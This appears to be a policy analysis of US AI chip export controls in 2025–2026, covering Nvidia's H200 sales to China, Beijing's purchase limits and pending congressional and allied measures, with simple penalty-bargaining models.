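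Political trouble at home may account for the rest. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing has denied trying to spy on him. On 16 November BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips. When Nvidia announced the halt the next day, it also created a board committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia may have given up a few billion dollars of sales to reassure Washington.

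Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after President Trump intervened. Two days later The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* still described the shipments as stopped. On 2 December, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that Huang was still defending licensed sales to China, so Nvidia may try to resume them.

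### Why Beijing held the chips back

Beijing may have limited purchases because Chinese companies no longer needed Nvidia's chips, because it was holding out for better ones, or because it wanted Chinese buyers to use Chinese chips.

Chinese companies asked Beijing for permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s even though officials were discouraging purchases, which is strong evidence that they still needed the chips. The applications for 3.4 million chips in the American records are weaker evidence, because Nvidia and AMD filed them and had good reason to ask for more than they expected to sell. Nvidia's applications also named two companies that Mast says are fronts for smuggling.

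Prices also suggest strong demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier, CNA reported. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. A few desperate buyers can push up prices in a small unofficial market, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the US rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion.

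Chinese factories could not have met that demand. Khawam's comparison implies that they would make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026, so the reported stockpile in Hong Kong was larger than a year's domestic output. When BIS restricted remote access in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. He would have had little reason to say so if Chinese chips were an adequate replacement. The best counterevidence is the weak demand for the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025, which shows that Chinese companies will turn down an Nvidia chip if it is poor enough value.

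If Beijing was holding out for better chips, its refusals seem to have worked once. It discouraged purchases of the H20 in August 2025, and four months later Trump offered the H200, which has about 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance. Refusing a weak chip can put pressure on Washington, because it gives Nvidia a reason to lobby for permission to sell one that Beijing will accept. Nvidia did press for permission to sell Blackwell chips, but the administration refused.

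Beijing also bargains openly over the controls themselves. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US*. Beijing could retaliate without announcing anything new, by letting its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled on 27 November.

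Once the H200 was available, Chinese officials allowed companies to buy limited numbers for training AI models and wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference (running finished models). Bargaining doesn't explain this policy, because a government withholding purchases to get Blackwell chips would have had no particular reason to treat training and inference differently.

That division makes more sense if Beijing was trying to build up Chinese chipmakers. Their chips are closer to Nvidia's in inference than in training, so officials let in foreign chips mainly where the domestic ones were weakest. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

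Suppose a Chinese company would gain $30,000 by buying an H200 and only $10,000 by buying a Chinese chip. A limit on imports would then cost it $20,000 for each H200 it couldn't buy. Beijing would accept that loss if it thought a sale for Huawei was worth more than that. American officials used similar reasoning when they argued that lost H20 sales would strengthen Huawei.

Huawei's sales, however, depend mainly on how many chips its suppliers can manufacture. If it can already sell every chip it makes, keeping out H200s deprives Chinese companies of computing power without increasing Huawei's sales. The benefit would have to come later, from assuring investors that new factories will have buyers for their chips. Chinese officials may think that is worth a few years of shortage.

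Fear of another cutoff gives Beijing a further reason to accept a shortage. In April 2025 Washington stopped H20 sales with almost no notice, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with US export rules. That cutoff does not fully explain Beijing's policy, because Bloomberg had reported in September 2024, when the H20 still needed no licence, that Chinese regulators were discouraging purchases of it. But each American reversal made it riskier for a Chinese company to depend on Nvidia. Trump said in May 2026 that Beijing "chose not to" approve the H200 because "they want to develop their own", according to a Tom's Hardware report relayed by Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes AI-written news.

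Beijing's official concern about backdoors is a poor explanation for its limits on private companies, since it allowed China's largest internet firms to install thousands of H200s. The concern may explain the stricter policy for government work.

The evidence therefore best fits the explanation that Beijing wants to protect Chinese chipmakers and reduce dependence on the United States. Bargaining probably influenced the timing. For example, the September 2025 actions came during trade talks, and Beijing began allowing in some H200s after Trump's visit in May 2026.

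### A weaker threat

In the earlier example, the outsider joined because the expected harm of 78 (a 0.78 chance of enforcement times a harm, H, of 100) was more than the 60 it would lose by joining. But H is 100 only if the outsider's government would otherwise let its companies buy as many chips as they want.

Suppose instead that the outsider admits only a quarter of the chips, for the work where they matter most, and that losing those would do it 45 in harm. Even if the members were certain to enforce the penalty, the expected harm would be 45 and the outsider would stay out. Making the penalty more credible therefore could not change its decision.

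Other governments can also learn something about H from Beijing's refusal. Any country can claim that it doesn't need foreign chips, but refusing them is expensive when its own companies are asking for them. A government that refuses them for a year must either expect to manage without them or care a great deal about not depending on the seller. Members of an agreement should expect such a government to hold out longer than one that only complains.

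The policy could also end because of its cost to Chinese companies, which have the same incentive to press Beijing as Nvidia has to press Washington, since each restriction costs a few large firms a great deal. Beijing relaxed its limits in the summer of 2026, a few months after it stopped the sales. If it keeps relaxing them, H will rise again, and so will the value of a threat to withhold chips.

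Beijing could also bring the chips stockpiled in Hong Kong into the mainland after Washington imposed a new ban. The United States could make the transfer illegal, but it would have great difficulty stopping it on Chinese territory. If the reported number is right, Beijing could turn chips away from the mainland for now and still have about 600,000 available if a penalty came. That would make a new cutoff less harmful for as long as the H200 remained useful.

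These effects are partly welcome to the United States, which wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. Each H200 that Beijing refuses stays out of mainland data centres without diplomatic damage to Washington. Such refusals do not help an agreement that withholds chips to recruit members, because an outsider that has learned to live without the chips has less reason to join.

### A cheaper penalty

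When the target refuses to buy, the penalty also costs the member's own firms less, which lowers L in the condition S + B > (w × L) + O. A government does not back down if the security gain (S) plus the cost of backing down (B) exceeds its firms' loss (L), weighted by w, plus any offers (O). The government that gave in to its chipmakers when w was 1.6 did not meet this condition, with 50 + 10 = 60 on the left and 1.6 × 40 = 64 on the right.

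If the outsider admits only a quarter of the chips, the chipmaker's loss from the penalty falls to 10, since it could not have sold the rest anyway. The security gain falls by less, because the outsider admits chips for their most valuable uses first. If S falls to about 22 and B stays at 10, the left side is 32 and the right side is 16, so the government that would have relaxed the penalty now keeps it.

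Revenue loses its appeal as well, since the 25% tariff raises little when Beijing admits few chips.

The H200 is a partial test of this. Nvidia's November forecast included no licensed H200 sales to China, so if BIS had restored the presumption of denial that month, the company would have lost no sales it had forecast. In April 2025, by contrast, Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in a single quarter.

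Even so, Huang continued to argue for access to China, because Nvidia cares about possible future sales there. Suppose the company thinks there is a one in five chance that Beijing will open its market, and that an open market would be worth $20 billion a year. Permission to sell is then worth $4 billion a year on average, even while sales are zero. Nvidia would therefore keep lobbying, though less than if the $20 billion were certain.

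Nvidia also has a lot of other business in China, including reported orders for RTX Pro 5500s worth about 15 times its licensed sales in the October quarter. Withholding only H200s might cost little, but a full cutoff that an agreement might impose would put those orders at risk. Members should therefore estimate the cost of a penalty from everything the outsider buys, including products that need no licence.

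The saving also lasts only as long as the outsider keeps refusing to buy. If it reopened its market, the chipmaker's loss in the example would go back to 40, and the government would again prefer to relax the penalty. So the penalty would be harder to keep when it hurt the outsider than when it did little harm.

An outsider could exploit this by controlling how much it buys. Before members decide whether to enforce a penalty, its government could encourage its firms to place large orders with the members' chipmakers, which would then lobby for permission to fill them. Nothing shows that Beijing planned its H200 policy this way, but its approvals of purchases of more than 400,000 chips in January 2026 could have had that effect, because they gave Nvidia a visible reason to seek licences for chips it could not deliver at the time.

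Trump's intervention on Huang's behalf may have made the tactic more attractive. National Herald's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia return offers China a possible opening* argues that Beijing may see it as a sign that Trump will act to protect business and financial markets. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese researcher at Tsinghua University quoted by The Straits Times, expected little change in Beijing's calculations because it cares about whether the restrictions themselves change.

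### How far this applies to other countries

Most potential outsiders could not copy Beijing. A country without chipmakers would have to give up most advanced AI computing or rent it from companies in a member country. H would stay high for such a country, and an agreement's members could doubt any claim that it did not need the chips. It would probably also buy fewer chips than China, so the members' firms would have less to lose from refusing to sell.

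China is the exception, and it matters because an agreement to restrain advanced AI would achieve little if China stayed outside. Chinese industry can replace some imports, and the Chinese market is large enough to give foreign chipmakers a strong reason to lobby. Domestic output is still far below what Chinese companies want, so a complete cutoff in 2026 would have hurt them badly. The harm a cutoff would do shrinks each year that Chinese factories expand, which would weaken any agreement that relied on threatening one.

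## Attempts in Congress to limit the president's discretion

The president controls chip exports under powers Congress gave him, mainly in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Congress can take some of them back. While he holds them, a chipmaker that wants a control relaxed needs to persuade only him or his appointees. Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump over the H20 and H200 chips, and Trump allowed their sale. Members of both parties have tried to make such sales harder to approve. Nvidia and the White House defeated their main attempt in December 2025, but a year later congressional leaders agreed to put three more bills into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill.

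### Whose agreement a sale needs

At present, if Congress does nothing, a sale can go ahead once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a licence. Congress can stop it only by passing a law. If a law banned the sale, the ban would stay in place until Congress passed another law to lift it.

The president can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him, or 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators if everyone votes. A president who wants to allow a sale can therefore defeat an attempt to block it with the support of only 34 senators. Passing a law to lift a ban takes far more support, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate.

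| What the law provides | Who has to support the sale |
|---|---|
| Officials may license it | The president |
| Officials may license it after notifying Congress, which can pass a law to block it | The president and either 34 senators or 146 representatives |
| The sale is illegal | The president, 218 representatives and usually 60 senators |

A chipmaker has good reason to fight a ban before it becomes law, when it may need to persuade only the few leaders who settle the final text of a bill, as Nvidia did in 2025. Removing a ban once it is law takes hundreds of votes in Congress.

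### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before they exported advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern". To get a licence, an exporter would have had to certify that American customers had been offered the chips first and were not still waiting for orders, and that the foreign buyer was not getting better terms.

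Supporters argued that advanced chips were scarce, so each one sold to a Chinese company was one an American company could not buy. This argument appealed to both security officials and large firms. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, reportedly backed the bill. Some American AI developers have also endorsed export restrictions, and Khawam points out that they compete with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

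Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, so the bill would solve a problem that did not exist and restrict competition worldwide. The White House also opposed the bill, arguing more broadly, as it had with the H20, that Chinese AI should run on American chips. The certificate would also have been awkward to administer. An American company might order more chips than it needed, or leave an order open because its data centre had no electricity yet, and either could hold up an export without any real shortage.

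The first-refusal condition would have restricted exports more when American demand was higher. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips. If American customers want 110, it can't sell any to China, but it loses little because it still sells all 100. If they want only 70, it can sell the other 30 to China. The condition would be strictest when it cost Nvidia least, so a government could easily keep it. But it would be a poor penalty, because the number of chips an outsider could buy would depend on American demand rather than on what the outsider did. The condition would hardly have affected the H20, since few American customers wanted it.

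The Senate passed its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, in October 2025. The vote was 77 to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The House's version did not include the act, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it. Eastland, who covered the later bills for Bloomberg, notes that the White House usually lobbies for its last changes at this stage. Nvidia led the campaign to remove the act, with the White House's support, and the negotiators left it out. Trump announced the H200 sales the same week the House passed the bill without it.

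Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act. If so, the campaign cost about 0.2% of the $2.4 billion Nvidia made from licensed sales to China in a single quarter of 2026. This comparison exaggerates the return, because the act might not have stopped all those sales, but it still illustrates Olson's point that a firm with a concentrated interest can easily afford to lobby.

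At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested that money from Nvidia and its CEO, Jensen Huang, explained why the administration had allowed the sales. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records her listing $1 million that Huang gave to Trump's inauguration, another $1 million to dine with Trump, and $25 million that Nvidia pledged towards a White House ballroom. The payments don't prove her claim, because some officials favoured exports for their own reasons.

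A January 2026 BIS rule revived one part of the act in a weaker form. It requires H200 exporters to promise that American customers will not have to wait longer, but BIS can drop the condition without asking Congress.

### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a formal role in chip exports. His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, six days after BIS relaxed its policy on the H200. The committee's version would treat chips differently according to their power, Khawam explains:

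- **Chips stronger than the H200**, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell chips: the Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence for a country of concern, and the president could not waive the ban.
- **The H200 and similar chips already on the market:** the department could grant a licence, but only after giving two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice, or 60 during the summer recess.
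- **Similar chips first marketed after 1 January 2026:** the department would have to refuse these too, even if they were no stronger than the H200.

The countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The rule for new chips is meant to prevent another H20.

The bill would also cancel existing licences for these chips. The department could not grant new ones until two weeks after the administration had given Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. The performance limits would then stay fixed for at least two years. American cloud companies that met security standards could install chips in most other countries with fewer licences, which gives some large technology firms a reason to support the bill even though Nvidia opposes it.

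During the notice period, Congress could block a sale by passing a joint resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. A president who had just approved the sale would presumably veto the resolution. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s, but none of the roughly 300 resolutions members have introduced has blocked a sale. In 2019 both chambers voted to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

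Even the Congress that takes office in January 2027 would struggle to override a veto. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If every Democrat voted to block a sale, they would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The committee's 42 to 2 vote suggests many Republicans dislike the sales, but voting for a bill in committee is easier than voting to overrule a president of one's own party.

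The record of 300 failures understates Congress's influence because it omits sales that the government dropped because Congress would object, just as records of sanctions omit threats that worked. The State Department usually shows the committees a proposed arms sale some weeks before formal notice, and it generally waits if a senior member objects. But this arrangement is voluntary, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite an objection. The chip bill does not include an informal stage, and Khawam doubts that one would develop while the administration opposed the bill's aims.

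Under the bill, the committees would still have known about chip licences in 2026 before BIS issued them, and could have made the administration defend them. By 11 May BIS had licensed chips for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies, but the public learned the details only when Mast released the records in November. Advance notice would raise B, the political damage from backing down in public, though a president who didn't mind the criticism could still go ahead.

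### The case for and against a ban in law

The ban on the strongest chips would limit the president much more than the notice procedure, and it has a good precedent. After a dispute over technology transfers to China, Congress used the defence bill for fiscal 1999 to treat commercial satellites as weapons and move their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department. American satellite makers complained for years that they were losing customers, and a European competitor advertised satellites without the American parts that the rules covered. Congress did not give the president back his discretion until January 2013, about 14 years later. A control written into law can therefore last a long time despite lobbying and backfill.

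The satellite case also counts against such laws. Khawam warns that a ban can last through inertia after the reasons for it are gone, whereas a notice procedure lets policy change with circumstances. He would prefer notice even for the strongest chips, as long as the president could not waive it in an emergency. Critics of notice say it is too weak because a president can use his veto to protect any sale.

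White House officials objected that the bill would take power from the president. When a social media post called it an assault on presidential authority, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied "Correct". The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, so the bill is probably lawful. A stronger objection is that a ban would prevent trades like the one in 2025, when the administration used the H20 in talks with China over rare earths. That would be a loss only if the concession the president could get were worth more than the control.

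The bill also faced a campaign on social media, where about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar criticisms within two days in January. Two of the posts contained the same typo. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has shown who paid for the campaign, if anyone did. The committee still voted for the bill by a wide margin.

Treaty members would use a chip ban to get an outsider to join, so they would need to be able to lift it quickly once it did. If lifting the ban took a new act of Congress, the outsider might doubt that it would get the chips even after joining. A law could avoid this by stating in advance which actions by the outsider would end the ban. The AI OVERWATCH Act has no such terms because its purpose is to keep the chips out of China.

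### Tracking chips and renting them

A ban on sales does little if buyers can smuggle chips or use them in another country. The Chip Security Act, introduced by the Republican representative Bill Huizenga, would address smuggling by directing the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking exported AI chips or monitoring stocks of them, so that sellers and officials could spot diversions. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking was untested and might be infeasible, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud customers to install software that can report where its processors are. The requirement may make Beijing less willing to admit American chips, since Chinese officials had cited proposals for location tracking when they questioned the H20's security.

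The Remote Access Security Act, from Republican representative Mike Lawler, would extend export controls to the use of controlled technology over the internet. A Chinese company that can't import a Blackwell chip may now be able to rent one in Malaysia.

BIS acted on the same problem with its rule of 16 November, which requires a licence to supply large data centres that serve Chinese-owned companies (National Law Review, 2026). The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips between buildings. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule excludes commercial recommendation systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people.

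The rule tightens controls significantly but leaves the decision with the administration. BIS reviews applications case by case, and a later rule could raise or abolish the threshold. Eastland reports that the Commerce Department issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. If so, officials outside BIS can push for stricter controls as well as looser ones, and it matters who has the president's attention.

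### Huang's resignation and the defence bill

In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Beijing denies spying on him, and Huang has testified that he never believed she was a spy. The report mattered politically because Megaspeed already faced accusations of helping restricted chips reach China.

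It also drew attention to enforcement, which gives officials as much discretion as licensing does. Commerce Department agents had investigated Megaspeed for months on suspicion of smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite the Times. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. BIS did not add Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies until 23 November 2026, nearly a month after the Times story. A company that can slow an investigation may not need to get the rule changed, although the public record does not establish that Nvidia slowed this one.

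Huang resigned on 12 November. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, then reinstated him on 23 November. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that in the meantime Trump had pressed the directors to change their minds, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to put them in touch with officials who could reassure them. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" on whether his return was a security risk. Trump took credit for the reinstatement.

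His intervention is evidence of w, the weight he gives to Nvidia in the condition used earlier. Outsiders could reasonably conclude that he would be reluctant to let a penalty damage the company. The intervention also led legislators of both parties to press harder for limits that did not depend on him. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, had both said they wanted chip restrictions in the defence bill.

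Republican leaders had a further reason to act in December. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that December was their last chance to set the terms, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The American broadcaster VOA explains that the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and that any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

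On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. His was the last approval needed, according to Eastland's unnamed sources, and the negotiators had made only minimal changes. Lawler's bill is not one of the three, but the new version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would also limit remote access.

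Published accounts differ on how long the ban on Blackwell sales would last. Eastland describes it as lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues wrote a few days earlier that the updated bill would make it permanent. If an 18-month ban took effect at the end of December 2026, it would run until mid-2028, when Trump would still have about seven months in office. If it then expired, Nvidia would again need only the administration's consent to sell the chips. Extending the ban would require a new law, which the president could veto. If the ban were permanent, Nvidia would need a new law to resume sales.

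As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and the bill had not become law. Reports on the new version focus on the ban, so it is unclear whether the notice procedure in the January version survived.

The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but it met unusual difficulty in 2026. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran, and in July the House approved its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The dispute over the war was still unresolved in December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune hoped to combine the defence bill with a measure to fund the government, whose money ran out on 11 December (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*).

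A veto looks unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), expects Trump to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it because he wants its money for the military and the war. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him, but an override would be harder this time because the House's vote in July was 70 short of two-thirds. However, he has less reason to veto the chip provisions than he had in 2025, because he has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. In the same Marketplace report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group that supports AI safety measures, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

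### What held and what did not

Nvidia's lobbying has succeeded against the H20 restriction, the presumption of denial for the H200, and the GAIN AI Act, but it has not won permission to sell Blackwell chips to China. Trump considered allowing sales of a weaker version in 2025, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior advisers reportedly talked him out of raising Blackwell with Xi Jinping that autumn.

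One reason may be that Nvidia could usually sell a Blackwell chip to another customer but could rarely do so with an H20. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because the H200 is a standard chip too. But by December 2025 the H200 was a generation old and American customers were moving on to Blackwell, so it was becoming easier for Nvidia to argue that China should have chips that others no longer wanted.

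The danger is also easier to explain for a leading chip. Officials could play down the H20 and the H200 as outdated, but that argument did not work for Blackwell in 2025. It will be stronger for Blackwell now that Nvidia is selling its successor, Rubin. A law that fixed the performance limits would stop officials from using a chip's age to justify new licences, at least until the limits expired.

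Trump has supported the ban, so it has not faced its hardest test. It might collapse quickly if he changed his mind before Congress put it into law. It has held only in that officials have issued no licences. Huang told the Senate on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and sellers there were offering servers with Blackwell chips. Until November, Chinese companies could also rent such chips abroad without the new licensing checks.

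A ban on the newest chips also does less harm to an outsider that can still buy older ones. The H200s that China could buy under the American cap have about the same total processing performance as 250,000 B300s, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip of 2025, though China would pay more for buildings, electricity and connections between chips. In the earlier example, a complete cutoff would do the outsider 100 in harm and joining would do it 60. A ban that left this much computing power available might do far less than 60, so an outsider could be certain that the Blackwell ban would be enforced and still stay out.

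## Penalties shared among allies whose firms lose sales

Congress can stop an American president from licensing chip exports, but it has much less power over other governments whose companies sell to the same customer. Supplier countries that agree on a penalty all have to keep it up, even though some of their companies will lose far more than others. The closest current example is chipmaking equipment, which American, Dutch and Japanese companies sell to China under different rules.

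### How one country's sales undo the others' restraint

Backfill, in which a foreign supplier takes the refused orders, reduces the security every member gains from refusing to sell. The companies that refused may also lose the customer permanently if it redesigns its products around the new supplier.

In a hypothetical example, countries X, Y and Z sell the same kind of chip to an outsider, and each would gain 40 in security if all three refused to sell. Any one of them could supply what the outsider needs most, so the gain disappears as soon as one sells.

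| Country | Security gain if all refuse | Profit its firms lose by refusing | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Y | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | +20 |

Suppose each government gives its firms' profits the same weight as security (w = 1) and suffers no extra loss for backing down. X relaxes the penalty first, because its firms lose more in profits than the country gains in security. Y and Z would have kept the penalty, but once X is selling, their firms would lose 30 and 20 in profits with no gain in security, so they start selling too. If all three had kept the penalty, together they would have gained 120 in security and lost 100 in profits.

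An agreement can help by giving members more to lose if they leave. If relaxing the penalty damaged X's relations with Y and Z by 12, X would lose 52 and gain 50 by leaving, so it would stay.

Without that cost, even Y might leave first, because a country that relaxes alone can win customers the others turned away. If those customers were worth another 15 in profit, Y would gain 45 by selling and lose 40 in security. Z would gain only 35, so it would stay.

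Members can also abandon the penalty one after another if backfill is incomplete. Suppose X could replace only some of the refused chips, leaving Y and Z a security gain of 25. Y would leave because its firms are losing 30. Y's sales might then cut the remaining gain to 10, and Z would leave as well.

The result changes if each country makes a different part that the outsider cannot do without. Then Z could refuse to sell on its own, lose 20 and still gain 40 in security, whatever X and Y did. This penalty is much more robust, but each country would still prefer that another one refuse.

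### Who sells China its chipmaking machines

A chip factory uses lithography machines to print patterns on silicon wafers, deposition machines to add thin layers of material, and etching machines to cut the patterns into those layers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML and Japan's Nikon make the next best, called immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron in deposition and etching.

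If only the United States blocks sales of etching machines to China, Chinese customers can turn to Tokyo Electron. One country's refusal comes closer to being enough in lithography, where only the Netherlands had EUV machines to sell in 2019. That year the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of one to China under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

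The allies have been slower to restrict other machines. The United States limited its equipment exports in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed with licensing rules in July and September 2023. Chinese companies rushed to buy what they still could, and in the first half of 2024 they accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales. According to IO+, they bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 DUV machines are running in Chinese factories. By exposing each wafer several times, Chinese engineers can use these machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend chips, though at higher cost and with more defects.

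The controls also leave a gap in servicing. American companies are not allowed to service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The machines need constant adjustment and new parts, and the two companies keep full-time staff at the factories.

### What each country stands to lose

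ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales, down from 29.1% in 2025, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. That is about €9 billion of the €44 billion to €45 billion in total sales the company forecasts, compared with between €9 billion and €10 billion of about €33 billion in 2025. China's share fell mostly because customers elsewhere were buying much more.

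A complete ban might cost ASML less than €9 billion a year, because some of its customers already want to discuss orders for 2029 and 2030, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. A company that can't meet demand can sell a machine barred from one market to a buyer in another. But many of the waiting customers may want EUV machines, which ASML can't necessarily build with the same parts and staff. It also can't move its service work in China to another country. That work is usually estimated to bring in $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, or about 3% of ASML's total revenue.

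Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October 2026 that tighter limits would push China to develop rival machines faster. The Information had reported in July that a Chinese company had begun making an immersion DUV machine, though analysts doubted it could make many soon. Dassen has an interest in making this argument, but it may still be right.

The Dutch government has taken ASML's side. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June 2026 to lobby against a bill that would force allies to tighten their rules. In November he told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to". The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, made the government's opposition clear during a visit to Beijing.

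Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Germany has its own companies to protect, since Zeiss and Trumpf make essential parts for ASML. Zeiss said the American measures would disproportionately burden European companies.

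The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, asked for controls that allies agree on. ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Europe's present system has had no leaks. That claim doesn't answer the American complaint, which is mainly about sales and servicing that European rules allow.

Japan's exposure is at least as large. China provided roughly 40% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the year to March 2025, when Chinese factories were buying heavily. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Toyota had privately warned officials that Beijing might respond to new chip controls by cutting off minerals that carmakers need. A government deciding whether to keep a penalty therefore also has to consider possible losses at companies that don't sell chips or chipmaking machines.

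Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China with American equipment, so the South Korean government pressed for relief from the American controls. In 2023, Washington gave both companies a standing exemption. The Trump administration replaced it with annual licences for 2026, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*.

The change gave Washington more influence over Samsung and SK Hynix and made their future access to Western tools less predictable. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both were spending more on their Chinese factories for NAND, the memory used for storage, despite this uncertainty. They may have been buying tools while they still could, as Chinese companies did with the H20.

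By November the administration was also withholding approval of American tools for SK Hynix's factory in Dalian, according to *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026). This control on China was holding up an allied firm's investment in the United States, putting pressure on SK Hynix's plan to build factories in New York State before a tax incentive expired at the end of the year. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) attributes the US$45 billion figure to two people who spoke to Reuters.

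The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which makes inspection machines, lose sales and service work that remain open to foreign rivals. John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the bill, said it would create "a level playing field" for American and allied toolmakers, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. American toolmakers that cannot get their own restrictions lifted therefore have a reason to support restrictions on their foreign rivals.

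### How the MATCH Act would press allies

The MATCH Act, one of three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to put in the defence bill in December 2026, would push allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. The bill as introduced in April named five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and gave allies 150 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would work in four steps:

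1. American officials start negotiating with allied supplier countries at once. Within 90 days they identify the machines that China can't make in quantity and the Chinese factories that matter most.
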